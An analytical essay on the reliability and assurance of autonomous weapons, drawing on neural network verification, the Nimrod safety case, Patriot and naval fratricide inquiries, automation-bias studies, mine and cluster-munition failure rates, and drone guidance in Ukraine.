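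Paterson and colleagues conclude that formal methods do not yet scale to the size of many industrial networks. Scalability was still one of the two qualities that a 2026 competition in neural network verification set out to compare (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

The tools can also be wrong. The 2025 competition awarded 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. One tool sampled inputs and could report that a property held without proving it, as its developer acknowledged. A weapons reviewer who reads that a network is "verified" should therefore ask which tool the engineers used and whether its result was a proof.

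A common property is local robustness, which means that the network gives an image the same label if no pixel changes by more than a small amount *ε*. Hawkins and colleagues point out that users learn little about how a network performs in rain from knowing that it tolerates pixel changes of less than 0.06. Rain changes many pixels in related ways, often by larger amounts. Engineers can do better by modelling a real disturbance, such as fog, and proving how much of it the network tolerates on each test image. The result then depends on how realistic the fog model is.

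Proofs are more informative when the inputs are a few physical quantities. ACAS Xu, which advises drones how to steer clear of other aircraft, has a neural-network version with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, and researchers have proved that regions where it should give an alert contain no inconsistent advice. Engineers might similarly try to prove that the radar-hunting munition's software never marks a signal between 9.3 and 9.5 gigahertz, a band used by civil ships, as an enemy radar. If the seeker can misread a frequency by 0.05 gigahertz, they should prove it for 9.25 to 9.55 gigahertz. The wider range would also cover the drifting component described earlier, as long as the drift stays within that 0.05 gigahertz margin.

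These competition problems mostly concern single outputs, but in a flying munition, each command changes what the munition senses next. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a separate competition for networks that control moving systems.

Engineers can't formally prove that a network never marks a civilian as a target, because they would have to define the set of all images that show civilians, and nobody has a formula for that set. Developers train networks on examples for the same reason. Engineers can prove that a network gives the same label to every image very close to one photograph of a farmer, but a person supplied the label for that photograph, and the proof doesn't cover photographs of other farmers.

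A better description of appearance would not solve this, because a lawful target and a civilian can look identical to the camera, as with the requisitioned vehicle described earlier. The network then receives the same input for both and gives the same output, which must be wrong for one of them. The neutral frigate's radar signal may likewise be identical to the enemy's. More information might distinguish the two cases, but a proof about the network cannot supply it.

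### The Nimrod safety case

The main criticism of safety cases is that people write them to confirm a decision they have already made. The best-known example is Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the fire started when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, a danger that dated back to the aircraft's design and early modifications.

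The safety case should have identified that danger. BAE Systems drew up the case with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the Review's conclusion that the task became essentially a paperwork exercise, and that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

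Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, reported that the operators had no part in writing the aircraft's safety case and that very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or not properly mitigated. He also criticised the diagrams that engineers use for safety arguments, because the diagrams start from the goal of showing that the system is safe and can become self-fulfilling.

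We can't judge from one disaster how often safety cases mislead people, and an investigator who knows how an aircraft was lost can trace the missed warning more easily than its engineers could have. But the criticism extends beyond the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave found several of the same faults in evidence to an earlier rail inquiry, and *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the published objections. The Military Aviation Authority acknowledges that, all too often, cases were stores of evidence with no coherent argument linking it. The danger of being misled seems at least as great for an autonomous weapon that commanders want urgently, especially if it already has a long clean record.

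### Making somebody argue the other side

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable if people use them properly. He recommended calling them "risk cases" and having the armed forces or their regulator write short ones in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. The writers should argue that they have controlled the risks, since no system is absolutely safe. The manual still uses the term "safety case" and defines it as an argument that the aircraft is safe. The name probably matters less than who writes the document and what they have to look for.

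Staff who write a safety case in-house know more about how crews really use the equipment, but they may be more committed to the programme. Haddon-Cave therefore also drew on the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who argued that a safety case needs someone with the skill to challenge its assumptions as well as someone to write it. The Nimrod case already had an independent adviser, so independence alone is not enough. The challenger also needs access to the raw test results, time to examine them, and enough authority to hold up approval.

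*Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further by requiring a systematic search for defeaters and a record of the answer to each. It also envisages countercases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. For the naval munition, a separate team could try to show that it will attack a neutral ship. The team would begin with shipping records and the radars that neutral navies carry, not with the munition's success rate. Officials should decide in advance which findings would stop the launch, because after years of spending they will be tempted to call any finding acceptable. For the Nimrod, a countercase might have argued that fuel would reach a hot pipe, with the record of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s as its first evidence.

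## Automated air defences in service and the people who supervise them

Armed forces have used air-defence weapons with automatic modes for decades, and official inquiries have examined some of their failures. Investigators could question the crews and study recordings, so these inquiries explain more than a service record does. A crew was at the controls in the best-documented cases, so those cases provide evidence on whether giving a person a veto makes such a weapon dependable.

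### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot is an American ground-based system that launches missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for over 35 years. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are much more likely. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance to crews was therefore not to use the automatic mode.

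An engagement with a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for an operator to control each step, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, the Army came to trust this mode too much, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq had begun its descent towards a base in Kuwait when an American Patriot battery shot it down, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The main events were:

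1. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers coded radio queries from friendly forces, developed a fault. The likeliest cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.
2. As the aircraft descended, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The crew's display showed one coming straight at them.
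3. The battery queried the track and got no reply. Its encrypted query was working, but it had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
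5. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The machine fault was in the Tornado. Patriot's software applied its criteria as written, but those criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat. This is a specification fault, like the overly wide frequency band in the earlier radar library example.

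The crew followed their rules and training and made no obvious mistake, but the task was badly designed. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

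*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the decision time as under ten seconds. The British figure is probably better, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, although the two figures may measure different parts of the decision. The British summary uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. It attributes the launch to the crew and does not name the firing mode.

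### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch, so they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This precaution contributed to the next accident, on 2 April.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the jet and killed its pilot.

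The false track was a machine fault. The officer also made an error, because he either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. But the new procedure made that error easy. When launchers were normally kept ready, an order to make one ready was routine. Once they were normally kept on standby, the same order became the decision to fire. Commanders had added this human decision without making its effect clear to the person taking it. Patriot could instead have switched to semi-automatic mode whenever a launcher left standby, which would have required a separate authorisation to fire.

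An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer could have aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley attributes the board's judgement to hindsight. He seems right about the order itself, but it's harder to judge whether the officer should have aborted, because we can't see what was on his screen.

### Why the crews trusted it

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The team read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

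Hawley traced the accidents to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators without checking whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the Army neither fully corrected the problem nor prepared crews for it. It also put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and trained them mainly in drills. The Army's board of inquiry judged the system too lethal for crews with such limited training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in keeping track of aircraft had "atrophied".

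The Army later changed the software and the training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But in a 2006 test of the new software, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". In 2017 Hawley reported that these mistakes still occurred, particularly when a test departed from its script.

Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 that it was heading for trouble, so he has some interest in being proved right, and he gives no error counts for the tests. But hindsight can't explain why the same errors recurred in later tests, and the British inquiry independently criticised the training. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Calling such a system "operator-supervised" overstates the crew's control.

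### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. American units made 11 engagements in total, of which two (18 per cent) were against friendly aircraft.

Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the same period, more than 4,500 for every ballistic missile. The two wrong engagements were only about one per 20,500 sorties, but nearly a fifth of all engagements were wrong because real targets were so rare. To keep the share of wrong engagements at 1 per cent, Patriot could have made at most about one per 450,000 sorties. Supporting that rate at 95 per cent confidence would take about 1.35 million sorties without an error, by the formula for failure-free tests given earlier.

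These rates are rough. With only 11 engagements, the 18 per cent is compatible with a true share of about 2 to 52 per cent. Sorties are also a poor measure of exposure, since some aircraft never came near a battery, others passed several, and the false ballistic-missile track came from interference. The full Defense Science Board report and the Army board's reports are secret, and no public record shows how many times crews stopped a wrong engagement or correctly left a doubtful track alone. Public evidence therefore cannot show how much more often Patriot made mistakes in automatic mode than it would have in semi-automatic mode.

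### Two cruisers and an anti-aircraft gun

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded an aircraft climbing and sending a civil transponder code, while crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter. The captain then decided to fire. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output, though "identified" is probably too strong a word for what the inquiry found.

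The main errors aboard the Vincennes were human, though the design of the task contributed to them, and the inquiry did not blame a machine fault. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so during a gun battle with Iranian boats an operator had to compare successive values on a smaller screen to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Training operators simply to trust the machine less might have helped the Patriot crews, who trusted a wrong classification, but it would not have helped the Vincennes crew, who overlooked correct data.

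In October 2007 a twin 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, killing nine soldiers. Some journalists initially suspected the software, and writers on autonomous weapons still cite the accident. South African officials later blamed a mechanical failure. If they were right, the gun did not select anyone as a target. The layout of the exercise also mattered, because people were within range of a loaded gun that could swing towards them. Much less public information is available about this accident than about Patriot, and it is weak evidence about automated target selection.

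A more recent inquiry concerns the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down an F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea in December 2024 and narrowly missed a second jet. The carrier's strike group had been under attack and had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, also in The War Zone, reports that people aboard the cruiser mistook the downed jet for another cruise missile.

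Task & Purpose reports that the Navy's investigation found the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that action at several levels could have prevented it. So a person decided to fire, and an automatic mode did not choose the target. It is harder to tell what the ship's equipment contributed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of failed equipment and rushed training behind the mistake.

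### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is good. Experiments, unlike inquiries, can measure how common each error is.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

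Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of rounds with advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least background knowledge of AI, 25 per cent among those with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent among those with the most. A short course could therefore make new operators more trusting before experience makes them more careful.

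Switching is not always a sign of bias, though, because someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a supposedly well-tested program. In practice rounds without a time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what makes people defer than of how often they defer wrongly.

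In a 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from the earlier sample. The comparison covered easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 per cent, but the totals used to calculate these percentages appear to include rounds with correct advice. When only rounds with wrong advice were counted, the adjusted estimates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

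The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and treats this as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably inflated. The researchers randomised the advice, so it should have been correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. The study counts 229 of those as rejections, but cadets scored 77 per cent in practice, so they had probably already answered correctly in many of those rounds and had nothing to change.

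The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, and they also gave more weight than civilians to whether the adviser had been well tested. But the surveys do not show that military training caused the difference, because the cadets were volunteers, they were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two surveys were three years apart. None of the cadets made the choice at the end of a long, uneventful shift with their own lives at risk.

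### A supervisor with seconds to veto

In these experiments, people formed their own judgement before seeing the machine's advice and had to act to accept it. A supervisor of a weapon in automatic mode sees the machine's classification first, and the weapon fires unless the supervisor intervenes. Both differences probably make mistaken engagements harder to stop. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure failures to act. They also cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A Patriot operator who has seen the system classify thousands of tracks correctly may therefore be less likely to notice an error.

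Supervisors can also veto engagements that should go ahead. Suppose a supervisor stops a share *v* of wrong engagements and a share *u* of right ones. With the numbers from Iraq, the supervisor would on average save 2*v* friendly aircraft and let 9*u* ballistic missiles through. If the supervisor vetoes at random, *u* equals *v*, and 4.5 missiles get through for every aircraft saved. A supervisor who stops half the wrong engagements and 5 per cent of the right ones would on average save one aircraft and let 0.45 missiles through.

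To check the software's judgement well, the supervisor needs information that the software hasn't used. In the Tornado case, headquarters had a wider picture of the airspace, and planners knew the route that returning aircraft would take. A crew that sees only a missile symbol and a failed query can do little more than agree with the software or guess.

Operators who have a minute to decide may be able to ask headquarters about a track, if the link works. When they have only ten seconds, commanders must have made most of the decision beforehand, by choosing the firing mode, narrowing the criteria and giving friendly aircraft a safe corridor home. The Defense Science Board recommended such corridors, along with more operator control. It also wanted the military to fix the encrypted IFF, which had already performed poorly in many exercises.

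Even these measures depend on friendly aircraft having transponders. A munition searching for vehicles on a road can't query a civilian car, so its supervisor would usually have even less information than the Patriot crews had.

### The lives these systems saved

The main evidence for automatic defences is that none of the nine ballistic missiles killed anyone or caused damage. Nobody knows how many people they would have killed, and the Defense Science Board noted that they were relatively slow and did not break up in flight, so they were easier targets than the Scuds of 1991. But they were real attacks, and human operators could not have managed the interceptions step by step. Hawley supports extensive automation against large missile attacks, and warns that operators who distrust the system can fail by holding it back.

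Removing the automatic mode would also have had drawbacks. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission, and says it was luck that no more missiles arrived.

People also misidentify targets when no automatic mode is in use. During the same war, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site. The U.S. Army says nobody was hurt. The captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg also made the decision to fire themselves. But to compare people with machines fairly, we would need error rates for both in the same conditions, and the public record doesn't provide them.

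The argument that Patriot's automatic firing saves lives is strong for ballistic missiles and much weaker for anti-radiation missiles. Only one of the 11 American engagements was against a supposed anti-radiation missile, and that target was the Tornado. Commanders could have kept automatic firing for ballistic missiles and required an operator's authorisation for other targets. This would not have saved the F/A-18, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile. The battalion would have needed a second radar, free of the same interference, to check whether the track was real.

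## Mines and cluster munitions: earlier rules on failure rates and fencing

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters many small explosives, called bomblets. Soldiers choose where to use these weapons and landmines, which hit whoever is there. Nobody can veto an individual explosion, whereas a Patriot crew can at least try to veto an engagement. Both are therefore the closest legal precedent for autonomous weapons. Governments have tried to limit the harm from mines and cluster munitions by fencing civilians out, capping failure rates and, in one treaty, banning most designs.

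### Fence the mines or make them expire

The main rules for mines are in the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The protocol took effect in December 1998, and the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* lists 106 parties.

An army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand must either keep them inside a marked and monitored perimeter or use mines that destroy or deactivate themselves on schedule. The perimeter needs a fence or an equivalent barrier, and soldiers must monitor it to ensure the "effective exclusion of civilians". The army must then clear the mines before it leaves, unless another state's forces take over these duties. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must always destroy or deactivate themselves on schedule, presumably because nobody could fence them in time.

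The fencing rule is weakest when the front is moving, because an army that loses a minefield to an enemy attack no longer has to maintain the fence. Civilians may then lose the fence's protection as the fighting reaches them.

For mines that expire, the protocol's Technical Annex allows no more than 10 per cent of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

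In a field of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may therefore remain after 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120 days. If 1,000 do remain, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of them, or 99 per cent. Those 990 no longer work as mines, but they still contain explosive, and a clearance team can't safely assume that any particular mine is disabled.

Most of the exposure comes early. If every mine works for 30 days, the field produces 300,000 mine-days of danger in that month. The next 90 days add at most 90,000. The last ten mines add 3,650 a year, so they would take about 82 years to match the first month. These ten may still kill more civilians than this suggests, because farmers return to their fields after the fighting ends.

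The annex limits how mines are "designed and constructed" but does not specify a test or a confidence level. To show by trials alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than 1 in 1,000 mines still work after 120 days, testers would need to leave about 3,000 mines in the ground for that long and find none still working.

### The M85 in trials and in Lebanon

The best evidence on whether such percentages hold in war concerns the M85, an Israeli artillery bomblet with a self-destruct device. In 2007 many governments regarded it as the most reliable bomblet available, and some wanted the treaty then under negotiation to exempt bomblets like it. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared its test results with what clearance teams found in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah. King was a former British bomb-disposal officer, Dullum was a Norwegian defence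 scientist, and Østern was an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity.

| Source of the figure | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's claim, armed duds only | – | – | 0.06% |
| British acceptance tests | – | – | 0.74% |
| Norwegian trials, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |
| Trial of British stock, 2005 | – | – | 2.3% |
| Lebanon, first site | at most 196 | 19 | at least 9.6% |
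| Lebanon, second site | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, third site | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Israel had not released its firing data, so the researchers used debris to work out how many bomblets had landed. Each shell carries 49 bomblets and leaves behind an empty casing and a part from its base. Teams searched the surface and the top 20 centimetres of soil and mapped what they found. At the first site they found four base parts, so at most four shells had opened there. They counted 19 duds, including one that had later exploded and killed a goat. The fourth base part may have come from a shell that scattered its bomblets elsewhere, in which case the failure rate was nearly 13 per cent.

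The researchers left out shells that opened too low or hit the ground unopened, because they wanted to measure the failure rate of the bomblets alone. Three such shells at the third site left another 43 duds. Including them would have raised the failure rate there from 12.2 to 25 per cent, which is closer to what the landowner had to deal with.

Clearance teams reported only places where they had found duds, so the sample leaves out any strike that worked perfectly. It is also small, with firm rates from only eight shells, so King and colleagues don't claim to have measured an average for all of Lebanon. But selection can't plausibly explain the gap from the Norwegian rate. If bomblets failed independently at that rate, fewer than 1 shell in 50,000 would leave six or more duds, as the one at the third site did.

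The M85 still failed less often than the older American bomblets that Israel also fired. The mine-action centre in southern Lebanon considered 25 per cent a realistic failure rate for all types combined.

### Why the trials were misleading

The M85 bomblet arms itself as it falls. A ribbon unscrews a striker, and spin from the shell slides the detonator into line. On impact the striker should hit the detonator. If that fails, a slow-burning charge should set off the same detonator a few seconds later. This back-up won't work if the bomblet never armed or the detonator is faulty.

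In the Norwegian trials the bomblets fell on flat, hard gravel, which suits an impact fuze, so the back-up was needed only 35 times in 9,408 drops. It worked 26 times, which lowered the failure rate from 1.38 to 1.11 per cent. In Lebanon about half the duds from shells that opened normally were fully armed, which means that both the impact fuze and the back-up had failed. Such double failures were roughly 50 times as common there as in the trials. An autonomous weapon's automatic cut-off could look equally dependable in trials that seldom trigger it.

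A stronger firing charge made the shells spin faster and raised the Norwegian failure rate from 0.92 to 1.47 per cent, probably because spin damages bomblets as they leave the shell. Some Israeli guns can fire an even stronger charge, though it is not known which charge they used in Lebanon. Bomblets can also fail because their ribbons catch in olive trees or because tired gun crews make mistakes.

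King and colleagues don't estimate how much each cause contributed. The two Norwegian charges differ by a factor of only 1.6, far short of the roughly tenfold gap between test and wartime results. Conditions in Lebanon were also fairly good, with mostly hard ground, professional crews and well-kept ammunition. The study establishes that the trials were a poor guide but only partly explains why. The tenfold figure comes from one design in one war, so it can't serve as a general multiplier for turning test results into wartime ones.

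The manufacturer's 0.06 per cent uses a narrower definition of failure that excludes duds that never armed. Norwegian scientists tested whether that exclusion was justified by putting unarmed duds in cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling. They expected no explosions, but 18 of 93 M85s went off. Whoever sets a failure rate for an autonomous weapon will also have to define failure carefully, for example by deciding whether it includes an attack on a decoy.

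A low expected failure rate can also change how people use a weapon. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed that 0.74 per cent of their M85s would fail. According to Human Rights Watch, as cited in the M85 study, this promise of reliability "lulled" British forces into taking less care with them.

### The American 1 per cent rule

In June 2008 the US Department of Defense ordered that any cluster munitions used after 2018 must leave less than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. Nobody could waive the requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019). Officials could measure the failure rate in an attack only afterwards, so they had to rely on tests beforehand.

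On 30 November 2017, a year before the ban was due to take full effect, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan reversed it. Under his policy, senior regional commanders can approve less reliable munitions in extreme situations, and the services keep their old stock until they have enough replacements, with no deadline. New purchases must meet the 1 per cent standard or have "advanced features" that reduce the risk from duds. A device that disarms or destroys the bomblet within 15 minutes is enough, according to The War Zone's *Here's What You Need to Know About the US Military's New Cluster Munition Policy*, and the M85 had a device of that kind.

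Shanahan argued in his 2017 memo that cluster munitions can cause less collateral damage than weapons with a single warhead. That may be true during some attacks, because commanders might otherwise fire many more shells, but the argument doesn't account for the duds left afterwards. In the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, the analyst Ryan Boone defended the change as a stopgap that avoided a "self-imposed capability gap". But in March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* still described the memo as the most recent American policy.

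The United States has also made an exception to its export rules. American law prohibits transfers of cluster munitions with a dud rate above 1 per cent, but the Biden administration sent some to Ukraine in 2023. While it was considering the transfer, the Pentagon promised only a dud rate below 2.35 per cent, according to Defense Daily's *Cluster Munitions Under Consideration For Ukraine Have Dud Rate Below 2.35%*.

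The United States is buying a new Israeli-made artillery shell, the XM1208, in a deal worth at least $210 million. It carries nine bomblets, and contractors put the dud rate below 1 per cent in testing, according to Truthdig's *New US Cluster Bombs Pose 'Severe, Foreseeable Dangers'*. Given the M85's record, the rate in combat may be higher. The smaller number of bomblets is a more dependable improvement, because at a 10 per cent failure rate an XM1208 would leave about one dud, compared with about five from a shell full of M85s. But the Army wants manufacturers to be able to make at least 30,000 rounds a year, which would contain 270,000 bomblets. Even at a 1 per cent failure rate, firing that many would leave 2,700 duds.

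### A ban based on design

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in May 2008, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions. It doesn't set a failure rate, but it exempts weapons that combine certain design features. An exempt munition must have fewer than ten submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be able to detect and engage a single target, and have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation.

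Inspectors can check most of these features by taking a munition apart, without having to decide whether gravel is a fair test surface or whether an unarmed dud counts as a failure. But a design rule can ban a munition that would have performed well and permit one that performs badly.

Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), issued with a new release of the M85 study, argues that the numbers alone justify a ban. Even a 1 per cent failure rate among the roughly four million bomblets fired into Lebanon would have left about 40,000 duds. The notice also compares two versions of an American missile. At a 10 per cent failure rate, 500 missiles with a single warhead would leave 50 duds, while 500 carrying 950 bomblets each would leave 47,500. This is a strong argument against relying on percentages alone, and it also applies to large numbers of cheap autonomous munitions.

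Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counts 124 member countries in the treaty banning these weapons and reports no confirmed use by any party since 2008. That record is encouraging, though the states that joined were probably those least inclined to use them. The United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all outside the treaty, used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people worldwide in 2025, and civilians made up 87 per cent of the casualties whose status was recorded.

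In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, citing "significant advancements" in the technology, including better self-destruct mechanisms. Norwegian People's Aid replies that no munition on the market or in development changes the M85 study's main conclusions. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland also gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. In December 2025 the Trump administration repealed a Biden-era policy on landmines, the Daily Herald reports. In the memo ordering a replacement, the Department of War promises to limit the risk to non-combatants while meeting "today's operational challenges".

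### Where the comparison fails

The protocol's percentages measure whether mines stop working on time, and the M85 figures measure whether bomblets explode. Neither measures whether the weapon hits the right person or object, because mines and ordinary bomblets don't classify what they hit. A mine that kills a farmer has therefore worked as designed. States could adapt the mine rule to cap the chance that a loitering munition stays armed after its mission ends, but they would have to write from scratch a limit on how often it mistakes something else for a target.

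Fencing is also harder when the weapon moves, because civilians would have to stay out of everywhere it could search or stray. Exclusion zones are meant to address this problem. But a two-hour flight requires an empty area for only two hours, while a minefield may have to stay fenced for years.

The ability to classify targets could make an autonomous weapon safer than a mine, which can't spare a child. A munition that reliably distinguishes warships from ferries, for example, can spare the ferries. The Convention on Cluster Munitions partly reflects this idea, since its exemption requires submunitions that find their own targets. But it doesn't require anyone to show how often they find the right ones. King and colleagues warned that these weapons are too expensive to fire in the numbers needed for a statistically meaningful answer.

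## What current wars show

Drones are now cheap enough that cost no longer prevents large numbers of trials. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them every month, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A week of well-recorded fighting could therefore supply more trials than many weapons get in their whole development. But the public evidence is mostly makers' figures, estimates from interviews and accounts by anonymous officials. Many of the reports also concern weapons that don't choose their targets, or software that only suggests targets.

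### The pilot chooses and the drone finishes

The typical weapon in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through its camera and crashes into the target. With automatic terminal guidance, often called last-mile navigation, the pilot flies until the target is in view and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it. In American terms, a drone with this guidance is a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the individual target.

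CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that this guidance raises the success rate from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The figures come from interviews, not a published trial. Several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with the figures. However, some of the companies interviewed make such guidance, and people fighting on the same front may have heard the figures from one another.

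The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. A rate of 75 per cent would be about six times better than an ordinary pilot's but less than twice as good as a 40 per cent pilot's. The study's summary of "three to four times" holds only if the starting rate is about 20 per cent.

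The two rates may also be calculated from different totals. Suppose 100 drones are launched, 60 get close enough for the pilot to mark a target, and 45 of those hit. The success rate is 75 per cent per marked target but 45 per cent per launch. If pilots flying by hand hit with 12 out of 100 drones launched, the improvement is from 12 to 45 per cent, and comparing 12 with 75 would exaggerate it.

CSIS also reports that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine. This may be the same estimate in another form rather than separate confirmation, since a 12 per cent success rate implies about eight drones per hit and a 75 per cent rate implies about 1.3. "Success" is also loosely defined: operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit the tank but not necessarily where the armour is thin.

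There has probably been some improvement, since so many independent users are unlikely to be wrong about the direction of the change.

 

The effect of the guidance would be easy to measure. A unit could toss a coin to decide which flights use it, and record every launch. If the true success rates were 40 and 75 per cent, about 30 flights with guidance and 30 without would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, so cost can't explain the lack of a published comparison.

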